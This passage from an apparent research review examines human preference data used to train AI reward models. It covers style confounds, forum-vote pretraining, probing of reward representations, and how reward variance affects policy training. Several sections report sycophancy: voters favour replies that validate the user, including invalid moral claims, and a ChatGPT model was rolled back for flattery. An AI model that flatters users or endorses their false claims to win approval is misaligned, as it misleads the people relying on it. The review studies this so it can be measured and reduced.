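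Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to such differences between models. For the pooled effect to be larger than the within-model effect, stronger models must flatter more on average. Prolific's explanation, that weak models happen to flatter, can't be right because it would make flattering replies lose more often and lower the pooled figure. The within-model figure may be too low, since a model's general strength could come partly from flattery.

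Even the smaller effect is enough to teach a model flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that when raters on average favour replies that affirm the user's stance, the reward that best fits their choices is also higher for agreement. When Prolific recalculated its leaderboard without the contributions of flattery, length and unfounded confidence, the new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the old one. But growing flattery may not show up in a leaderboard, because a ranking shows only relative positions and would not change if every model became more flattering together. Prolific has seen no such drift so far. The correlation between a model's order of release and its flattery is about 0.01.

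### Length, formatting and confidence

Some features are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between replies from two anonymous chatbots, uses similar counts to adjust its leaderboard. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site added the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items to the Bradley–Terry model:

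P(A over B) = σ(strength(A) − strength(B) + β · [style(A) − style(B)])

β is a list of weights, one per style feature. Fitting β together with the strengths removes credit for wins that a chatbot's length and formatting can explain. The ranking changed, and length mattered more than all the formatting features. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and emotional tone. But Arena warns that longer replies may have more substance, in which case the adjustment removes credit that a chatbot deserves.

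Traits such as confidence are hard to count, so *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to decide which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared its answers with people's choices. The measure equals the share of all pairs in which people chose the reply with more of the trait, minus the share in which they chose the one with less. In 10,000 Arena conversations from 2024, it was 17 percentage points for structured formatting, 16 for verbosity, 11 for factual correctness and 10 for confidence. On another dataset, where experts and non-experts judged the same pairs, the figure for verbosity was 30 to 32 points for experts, 37 for non-experts and 38 for GPT-4 Turbo, a language model doing the same task.

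Any such list of traits limits what researchers can find. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, started without one. They subtracted the representations of the two replies in each pair and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a network that describes each difference using a few features out of a larger set, here about four out of 32. A language model then looked at pairs in which a feature was strong and put it into words. Finally, a regression estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning at a given length. Some of the results:

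| Source of the choices | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
| PRISM (conversations on contested topics) | Asserts definitive opinions | −8% |

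On average, the readable features provided 67% of a reward model's advantage over guessing. Much of what the reward model uses can therefore be put into words, but the meaning of a high score depends on where the choices came from. Arena's voters penalised refusals, often choosing toxic replies over them, while HH-RLHF's workers penalised replies that complied with violent or illegal requests. A reward model trained on the Arena votes picked the right reply on 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest raised its accuracy to 46.2%.

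Length is just as inconsistently related to preference. In the data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, while HUMAINE's participants slightly preferred the shorter side. Correcting for one feature at a time may not help much. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length can shift training towards features that accompany length, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test of whether reward models rely on style, using Arena votes in which people rejected a reply that was at least 1.3 times longer than the chosen one and had at least as much formatting.

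All these estimates are correlations. Two replies usually differ in many ways at once, and a choice doesn't show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes influenced the choice and alphabetical order did not, but a standard preference model has no such prior.

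Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore had a language model list plausible reasons for choosing either option, condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, and restricted the preference model to those. In experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, with about 450 people each, this model predicted new choices better than one restricted to random dimensions. Letting participants correct the model's inferences could improve the predictions further. The features Prolific drew from explanations had made predictions worse, but Prolific had tens of thousands of votes to learn from. Plausible reasons are probably most useful when a model has only a few choices from one person.

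### Agreement with a user who is wrong

A reply that agrees with the user is flattery only if the user's claim doesn't deserve agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge each claim's validity and rate the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

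In HH-RLHF, the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. It varied widely with the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
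| Factual and contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Arena, whose voters favoured validation most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that were invalid. The researchers also see a risk in the harmless cases, because a reward model trained on data where most users are right can learn that agreement is good in general and then reward agreement with users who are wrong. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT model because of its flattery.

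### Populations that vote alike

Suppose 60% of votes go to reply A and 40% to reply B. Different populations could produce this split. Everyone might slightly prefer A and pick it six times out of ten. Or 60% of people might always pick A while the other 40% always pick B. Or 20% might always pick A while the other 80% have no preference and choose at random because the form requires an answer.

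| | Wavering | Divided | Mostly indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Two different people disagree | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| One person, asked twice, changes the answer | 48% | 0% | 40% |
| People who would choose "no preference" | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Anonymous forced votes reveal only the top two rows, which are identical. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that, in general, such votes determine nothing about the disagreement except the average lean towards A, however many votes are collected. The only exception is when everyone makes the same choice.

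Asking the same people twice does help, because it makes it possible to calculate how much people's leans differ. If each person's lean runs from −1 (always B) to +1 (always A), the variance across people is twice the difference between the second and third rows. That gives 0 for the wavering population, 0.96 for the divided one and 0.16 for the mostly indifferent one. A "no preference" button lets people report indifference directly. Both methods are needed to separate persistent disagreement from indifference in every case.

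A Bradley–Terry model can give reply A the same lead over reply B whether people waver, the population is divided, or most people are indifferent, but a developer should respond differently in each case. If people waver, averaging their choices makes sense. If the population is divided, different people need different replies. If most people are indifferent, either reply will do, or the developer can ask a better question.

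Knowing the voter would raise a model's best possible accuracy from 60% to 100% in the divided population but wouldn't raise it at all in the other two. Prolific's predictions hardly improved when it used participants' earlier judgments. This is only weak evidence against a sharp division, because fewer than half of the participants had made more than one decisive comparison. HUMAINE already has a tie option, and Prolific's planned repeat study would supply the other missing measurement.

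Pooling can also be unfair to people with strong preferences. If 60% of people find A slightly more useful and 40% find B far more useful, A wins the vote even though B might do more good overall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the worst case for policies trained on the pooled choices of diverse users. They find that with standard training methods, average satisfaction can fall short of the best achievable level by an unbounded factor, depending on how developers sampled the pairs. Typical losses may be much smaller.

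### Shortcuts in people's comparisons

A preference model also learns the shortcuts that people take when they compare. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studied choices about which of two hypothetical patients should get a donated kidney. In earlier interviews, some people considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many. Others counted how many attributes favoured each patient and ignored the size of the differences.

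Cousins and colleagues model a choice between two patients in two stages. The person first edits each attribute, for example by applying a threshold or ignoring it, and then combines the edited values to compare the patients. In the version they fitted, a patient's score is the sum of the edited values, so the model is a Bradley–Terry model that also learns the editing rules. For one participant, having one dependant instead of none mattered a lot and a second added little, while the years of life gained mattered only for patients with no dependants.

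The model's accuracy averaged 90% in each of two studies, one with 15 participants and one with 40. Ordinary logistic regression, which gives every attribute a fixed weight, averaged 90% and 89%. We therefore can't tell much from accurate predictions about how people decided. How they decided matters when the model is used on cases unlike its training data. A model that has learned a threshold gives a patient with one dependant nearly the same score as a patient with five, although the person whose choices it was trained on might, on reflection, think the number is important.

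Tallying, or choosing the option that is better on more attributes, can even create cycles. If patients A, B and C score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on three attributes, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three. Someone who tallies will therefore make circular choices even if their values aren't circular.

*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where users vote between two chatbot replies, warns that some users may not read both replies carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting. A reward model fitted to such votes would learn what makes a reply look good at a glance.

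### Where choices and correct answers meet

Pooling people's choices helps because their individual errors tend to cancel. If each of 101 voters has an independent 60% chance of picking the better reply, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. A reward model benefits in a similar way when it combines many choices about similar replies. But pooling preserves the errors that people share. If each voter instead has a 60% chance of picking the more flattering reply, the majority picks that one just as reliably.

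The votes contain information about quality. In HUMAINE, achieving the user's goal affected votes more than flattery did, and factual correctness ranked third among the traits Arena's voters favoured. Both results rely on a language model to judge quality, and its judgments could reflect some of the same preferences as the votes.

Questions with known answers avoid that problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces a pair from PRISM in which a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One chatbot answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is good to check recent sources. The person chose the correct answer, but it was also longer and more cautious, so a model can't learn from this pair alone that correctness was the reason. Across many pairs, correct answers will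 sometimes be short or blunt, and the model can then separate correctness from length and caution.

People have more trouble judging replies when they don't recognise the errors in them. Petrova and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. One found that human feedback underrepresented factual errors and favoured assertive replies. The other found that people were less sensitive to errors than advanced language models were, and cared more about whether a reply shared their stance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the chosen replies in HH-RLHF and Arena were slightly more likely than the rejected ones to endorse a claim that needed correcting. In HUMAINE, the conversation in which the model's confidence better matched the evidence was slightly less likely to win.

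A model can rank very differently on human preference than on other measures of quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on preference among the 28 models that Petrova and colleagues compared, but 13th on HELM, a set of technical benchmarks. The two rankings cover different models, so the gap is only a rough indication. Prolific reports a similar pattern in its own data. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, earned top marks for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half on preference. Participants found them careful and clinical, and preferred conversations that felt more alive.

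## Whether learned preference representations carry over to other tasks

A reward model starts out as a language model, so if a probe finds information about factual errors in its representations, that information may have been there before preference training. To show that preference training added it, researchers have to take two copies of the same base model, train only one on preferences, and test both on a new task. The preference training must not use the new task's labels. Otherwise, the trained copy may do better because it has already learned from them.

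A probe's accuracy on a reward model shows the effect of preference training only when compared with its accuracy on the base model. Suppose a probe recognises correct answers 75% of the time on the reward model. Preference training added fifteen percentage points if the same probe scores 60% on the base model, but only one if it scores 74%.

In many studies the untrained copy is an "instruct" model, which its developer has already trained as a chatbot, usually in part on people's preferences. These studies measure the effect of further preference training, which may be smaller than the effect of the first round.

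### Forum votes before paid comparisons

Internet forums hold far more choices than developers could pay to collect. When readers vote on several answers to a question, any two answers with different vote totals form a pair. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic trained preference models on such pairs before training them on ordinary human comparisons. They called this first stage preference model pre-training and hoped it would reduce the number of expensive comparisons they needed.

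*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) credits this early work with showing that forum votes help models learn more from small sets of human comparisons. That work found better results with the votes than without them, but only on a small scale, using about 5,000 human comparisons. Its test pairs also came from the same datasets as the pairs used for fine-tuning (the later, more specific training).

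Wang and colleagues tested the same idea with much more data. They trained a separate model with 7 billion parameters on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The model trained on votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, predicted 62.8% of choices on Chatbot Arena, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. Training on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 62.9%. Readers of mathematics answers and visitors to Chatbot Arena evidently prefer some of the same qualities.

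They then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs, and tracked the loss on other tests as the number of pairs grew:

| Kind of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: reject a well-written reply that is wrong or off the point | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective: pick the answer that matches a known solution or passes a check | No improvement on any of six tests | Falls slightly on two, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
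| Subjective: predict the judgments of voters, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The subjective tests resemble the training task most, so it is odd that scores on them did not improve. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style. Early in training, the models correctly judged 82% of the pairs in which forum readers had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the other pairs. With more data, the 57% figure rose while the 82% figure held steady, so the models came to rely less on length. Some of the people and language models that supplied the preferences in the subjective tests favour long replies, and a model that has stopped favouring them will disagree with those judges.

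Overconfidence can also raise the loss. If a model ranks 65% of pairs correctly, with a score gap of 1 in every pair, its average loss is 0.66. If more training doubles every gap without changing any ranking, the loss rises to 0.83. But Wang and colleagues also refitted the scale of the scores, which should remove this effect, and adjusted for length and formatting. The largest model then beat the 7-billion-parameter model on two of the three subjective tests, but more votes still didn't help. A limit on how predictable people's choices are, like the 66% Prolific encountered, could explain a flat loss but not a rising one.

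### Gains after fine-tuning

The with-and-without comparison comes from a later experiment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each model on the same human or AI preferences, one version with forum training and one without, and tested both on benchmarks unrelated to the forums. They report the gains as relative percentages, so that a rise from 70.5% to 78.8% appears as 11.7%. Averaging their scores for the 72-billion model within each group of tests gives these gains in percentage points:

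| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Objective | Adversarial | Subjective | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | +5.2 | +3.4 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | +3.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

In *WorldPM*, training on forum votes helped with tasks whose labels had nothing to do with forums. It helped most where other preference data was scarce, and the benefit nearly vanished when 800,000 other pairs were available. Fine-tuning also undid some of what the model had learned from the votes. Before fine-tuning, the model scored around 90% on two of the adversarial tests, one of which measures how well the model spots planted factual errors. After fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, it scored 79.5% on that test.

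It's less clear that the votes caused the gains. The 15 million pairs contain about 30 billion tokens of text, much of it about programming and mathematics, and the largest gains came on tests of those subjects. Training on that text may have helped regardless of how people voted. Training a model on the same answers with the votes shuffled would show whether the votes mattered.

### Turning a pair into a vector

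In *LRHP*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) represented each comparison as one vector instead of scoring each reply, because a vector might record what kind of preference the comparison expresses as well as which reply won. They joined the prompt and both replies into one text, added a special marker at the end, and ran the text through Llama 3 8B Instruct without its last layer. The vector is the model's representation of the marker, which can draw on all the text before it.

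The model was trained to predict from the vector whether the first or second reply was preferred. The training data contained 849,000 pairs from nine datasets, with the order of the replies shuffled. AI judges supplied more than a third of the labels.

This training requires only one bit per pair, whether the first or second reply is preferred, so any richer structure in the vector is a by-product. In plots, the vectors did group pairs by task and by type of preference, but the differences between tasks appeared in the early layers, where they might well appear in an untrained model too. The design is also not antisymmetric, so swapping the order of the same two replies can produce a quite different vector.

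Wang, Gan and colleagues put the vectors to two uses. One was choosing training data. They wanted reward models for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness choices, and took 4,000 of those pairs as a sample. For every pair in a large pool of other datasets, they measured its vector's average distance to the vectors in the sample. They trained a reward model on the 80,000 closest pairs and then fine-tuned it on Anthropic's. For comparison, they also chose pairs at random, and by the ordinary embeddings of the Llama model they had started from. Accuracy on Anthropic's test pairs was as follows:

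| Extra training pairs | Llama 3, helpful | Llama 3, harmless | Mistral, helpful | Mistral, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 71.8% | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Random | 71.2% | 72.4% | 61.8% | 64.3% |
| Closest by ordinary embedding | 73.0% | 73.5% | 62.9% | 65.3% |
| Closest by preference vector | 75.1% | 75.8% | 65.9% | 67.7% |

The last two rows differ in whether the model that produced the vectors had the extra preference training, and the vectors from the model with that training have an advantage of 2 to 3 points. But 86,000 of the pairs in that training came from Anthropic's dataset, the same one the reward models were meant to predict. The model behind the ordinary embeddings didn't have this training, so the experiment isn't a fair test of whether learned preferences carry over to other tasks.

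The other use was predicting how much better one reply is than the other. Annotators graded about 3,200 pairs on a four-point scale, and Wang, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 3,000 of the grades. The model with preference training matched the annotators' grades more closely than the plain Llama model at every amount of data they tried, reaching a rank correlation of 0.60.

This is a partial pass because, although the grades were new, the preference-trained model had already learned which reply won in each pair. About 200 pairs remained for the test, so the result is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way. The task also closely resembles the one the model had trained on, so success is weak evidence of transfer to other kinds of tasks.

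### Probing reward models on six dimensions

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, run a broader test with MRMBench, a set of probing tasks about single replies. The six tasks cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (whether the reply needs expert knowledge) and verbosity. For each task, the researchers train a linear probe on a reward model's representation of the end of the reply, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled examples. Each task has an easy version with two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and a hard version with a third label between them.

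In the main example, a General Preference Model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 79.6% on the easy version, compared with 75.2% for the Llama model itself. Much of the gap comes from harmlessness, which improved by 10.5 points. The other five dimensions improved by between 2.0 and 4.8 points.

Some of these scores are less informative than they appear. For complexity, 87% of the training examples are labeled "basic", and five reward models scored exactly 90.9%, most likely because their classifiers gave every reply the same label. Two reward models also scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness, well below the 68.7% and 78.1% scored by baselines of similar size. This could have the same cause. If so, either the information about harm had become hard for a linear classifier to find, or the classifier's single pass through the data was too short.

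MRMBench would pass the comparison if its baselines had no preference training beyond what their developers gave them. It is unclear whether this is the case, because Huo and colleagues introduce the baselines as models "trained as reward models using preference data" but then discuss them as the starting point that preference training improves on. They took steps to keep the test labels out of the reward models' training, such as excluding models known to have been trained on similar datasets.

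They also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how well a reward model trains a policy. They trained ten reward models, from two base models and five amounts of data between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs, and used each to train the same starting policy. On every dimension, the correlation between the reward model's probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. For overall win rates, the correlation was 0.89 with MRMBench, 0.78 with the RM-Bench benchmark and 0.34 with RewardBench.

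With only ten models, correlations of 0.89 and 0.78 are too close to tell apart. The models also differed in size and amount of training data, and anything that improves with both will correlate with the win rates. A harder test would use reward models of the same size, trained on equal amounts of different data.

### What the base model already contains

Galatolo and Beloucif found that probes predicted preferences about as accurately from models that had only learned to predict text as from the same models after their developers had tuned them. They trained the probes on chosen and rejected replies from several datasets, using three families of models. Accuracy was slightly higher before tuning in the Llama models and slightly higher after it in the Gemma and Qwen models. Accuracy varied far more between datasets. It was above 75% on Nectar, a collection of chatbot replies, and around 60%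 on HH-RLHF. Kirin's probes also predicted choices from a model that stayed frozen.

The models can't necessarily use this information. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked the smallest Qwen model which of two Nectar replies was better, it was right 49.8% of the time. A linear probe on the same model's representations, trained on 500 pairs, was right 75.3% of the time. To rule out memorised labels, they also tested Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, and got 78.3%.

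On the standard datasets, tuning moved the average representations of chosen and rejected replies up to 40% further apart. These datasets are a poor test of transfer because they resemble the ones developers probably used for tuning. PRISM is a better test because its participants come from many countries. On PRISM, the two averages were distinct in the pretrained model, but tuning brought them close together or made them indistinguishable.

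Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment erases preferences that differ from those used in training. The experiment passes the comparison, and the result is negative, but it does not establish erasure, because two groups of points can have nearby averages and still be easy for a classifier to separate. Probe accuracy on PRISM before and after tuning would be better evidence than the distance between averages.

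### Separating opinion from wording

Text embeddings are useful for studying what preference training adds. They are vectors from models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, and search engines use them to match questions to documents. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) examines whether closeness also predicts agreement. The data came from surveys and online deliberation platforms, where people write an opinion on a topic and then vote on or rate other statements. For each person, the researchers took two statements, one the person had rated higher than the other, and checked which was closer to the person's own text.

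The best ordinary embedding model, sentence-T5-XL, placed the higher-rated statement closer 65.2% of the time, averaged over 11 datasets. Three other widely used models did so 58% to 60% of the time. People who agree tend to use the same words, so the models could get these results by detecting similar wording rather than similar opinions.

To separate the two, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 875 opinions in two ways. One version kept the opinion and changed the words. The other kept most of the words and reversed the opinion. For instance, a participant had written that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" gave a statement with the opposite view, which sentence-T5-XL rated as more similar to the original (0.87) than a paraphrase that shared its view (0.82). The models picked the version with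 the same opinion this often:

| Embedding model | People's own ratings | Rewritten opinions | Ratings, after tuning | Rewritten, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 61.1% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% | 58.6% | 27.4% |

Before tuning, the best model was at about chance once wording and opinion pulled in different directions, and the other three mostly followed the wording. Blair and colleagues explain this by splitting the difference in similarity into two parts:

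similarity to the preferred statement − similarity to the other = opinion part + wording part

Ordinary similarity gives full weight to both the opinion part and the wording part. When the two favour the same statement, as they usually do in real discussions, sensitivity to wording looks like sensitivity to opinion. The researchers prove that if the wording part favours the wrong statement on average, whatever the opinion parts are, then giving it any weight of at least 0 but less than 1 produces a lower Bradley–Terry loss than giving it full weight. Training on rewritten opinions should therefore teach a model to discount wording. Too much of this training would teach the model to prefer *different* wording, so the researchers stopped it early.

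The researchers tuned the models on artificial examples about other topics, with opinions written by one language model and rewritten by another. The models improved greatly on rewritten opinions, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the same instructions produced the training and test examples. The participants' ratings are a better test because none of their votes were used in training. On the ratings, sentence-T5-XL's accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average. It rose by 12 points on a discussion of Brexit but fell on three of the 11 datasets, including by 7 points on universal basic income. Since the training involved no human choices, the models carried over a general lesson about wording and opinion.

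In a further experiment, Blair and colleagues did use people's votes. They left sentence-T5-XL frozen and, separately for each dataset, learned a linear map that compresses its embeddings to 20 numbers, so that people's own texts would lie close to the statements they had voted for. The map's accuracy was 77.6% on new participants and 81.1% on the rewritten opinions, which were not in its training data. Votes on a topic were thus enough to train the map to distinguish opinion from wording. This is limited transfer, however, because the votes and the rewritten opinions concerned the same topics.

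Since the encoder was frozen, the information about opinion must already have been in its embeddings. The votes changed which directions in the embedding counted towards similarity. A more flexible, nonlinear map did worse, at 73.5% on ratings and 66.5% on rewritten opinions.

### When the choices come from somewhere else

If preference training mostly changes which features a model relies on, the choice of dataset matters, because features that predict one group's choices may be useless or misleading for another's. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested this with six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small model on half of the preferences, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. They tested both models on that dataset and on the other two that covered the same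 trait.

Improving on the training dataset didn't guarantee improvement on other datasets. One method, using Anthropic's harmlessness data, produced a larger model that beat its small teacher by 3.3 points on that dataset but scored 0.3 points below it on another. With the simplest training method, the larger models scored an average of 1.0 point below an equally large model trained on the original labels when tested on the training dataset, and 6.4 points below it on other datasets. The researchers estimate that the teacher's labels caused only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points, and the rest of the gap remained with correct labels.

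Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset pushes out features that would have been useful on others. Their remedy is a penalty for moving the representations of replies away from those of a frozen copy of the original model. They call it anchoring, and compared it with other ways of restraining the training. In points above the teacher, for Llama models trained on a helpfulness dataset called HelpSteer3:

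| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | +1.7 | +1.5 | +4.8 |
| Stopping early | +2.5 | +3.8 | +6.3 |
| Keeping the weights near their starting values | +2.7 | +4.2 | +9.0 |
| Anchoring the representations | +3.6 | +8.2 | +7.9 |

Every restraint on training helped on the other datasets, which supports the suspicion that unrestrained training loses something useful. The right amount of anchoring may be very small, though, since the weakest of the three strengths that Le and colleagues tried worked best.

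These experiments compare a trained model with a smaller trained model, but never with an untrained copy of itself, so they can't show whether preference training on one dataset improves predictions of choices in another. They do show that accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere.

Anchoring also failed for Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, which remained worse than their teacher at predicting Anthropic's helpfulness choices, whatever strength and layer the researchers tried. The two datasets differ in prompts, reply style and annotator instructions, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the gap may come from disagreement between the annotators about what makes a reply helpful, which better representations wouldn't remove.

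## Whether better choice prediction trains better models

During training, a policy writes several replies to a prompt and the reward model scores them. An update makes the replies that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' replies. Over many updates, the policy drifts toward replies that were rare or absent among the ones people compared. The reward model must then score text unlike its training data, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

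Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, have it write n replies to each prompt, and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling.

### Picking replies and training policies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a benchmark score predicts success in both uses. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. In every area but the last, the reward model scores four replies and must score the one good reply highest, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

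The benchmark's labels mostly record whether a reply is right, not whether a person chose it. For example, a program checks whether a reply followed an instruction to avoid the letter u. The benchmark therefore doesn't directly measure how well reward models predict people's choices, although many of the models it tests learned from pairwise choices.

To test best-of-n sampling, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies to each question from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

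They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60.

Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy had different starting models, even if the reward model was among the best on the benchmark. Even a small difference could cause this, as when the reward model started from Llama Instruct and the policy from Tulu, two versions of the same base model. Training the reward model on different prompts from the policy's also made results worse. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

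The reported figures are for the best checkpoint of each policy over a range of training settings, so they don't show any decline later in training. Some of the reward models on the plateau may therefore be worse than they look.

Other studies found that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts the quality of policies trained with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' quality, while accuracy on the study's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out their reasoning. Their accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at only 0.38 with policy quality, compared with 0.92 for a measure that also checks the reasoning. Huo and colleagues' probes had also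 tracked win rates better than RewardBench did. The researchers who proposed these three more successful measures also ran the tests. In *R-Align*, the reward models' accuracies on another benchmark were all between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that a correlation with policy quality would be hard to detect.

### The same ranking with a different spread

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) build on this difference in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

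Suppose a policy answers the horseshoe question with one of three replies, each a third of the time. The first gives the rules and the dimensions, the second gives only the dimensions, and the third gives neither. Two reward models, one steep and one flat, correctly rank the replies in that order, so both have perfect accuracy. The steep model scores them 1, 0 and −1, and the flat model scores them 0.1, 0 and −0.1.

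In the simplest kind of policy, each reply has one adjustable number, and a higher number makes the reply more likely. Without a KL penalty, an update changes this number as follows:

change = step size × reply's probability × (reply's score − average score)

With a step size of 1, the steep model raises the best reply's number by 1 × ⅓ × (1 − 0) = 0.333. The flat model raises it by only 0.033. After one update, the probabilities are:

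| Reply | Before | After, steep model | After, flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and dimensions | 33.3% | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| Dimensions only | 33.3% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| Neither | 33.3% | 23.0% | 32.2% |

The flat model needs about ten updates to get as far as the steep model gets in one.

Multiplying the flat model's scores by ten would solve the problem here, and developers often rescale scores. But if the flat model also gave a score of −1 to gibberish that this policy never writes, its scores would cover a normal range overall, and rescaling them by that range would leave the three actual replies as close together as before. The scores need to vary among the replies that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues call this variance the reward variance, and it is 0.67 for the steep model and 0.0067 for the flat one.

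They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 100 makes this minimum time about 4.6 times as long. The actual slowdown can be greater, as in the example. For simple policies like the one above, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives one excellent reply by far the highest score. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so different policies can need different reward models.

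None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This may partly explain why benchmark scores predicted best-of-n results much better than training results.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's own scores closer together without changing their order. Four of the six show the pattern:

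| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with the squeezed model improved the true score (ArmoRM's) much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model worked better than ArmoRM itself, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from ArmoRM, and the true score could fall.

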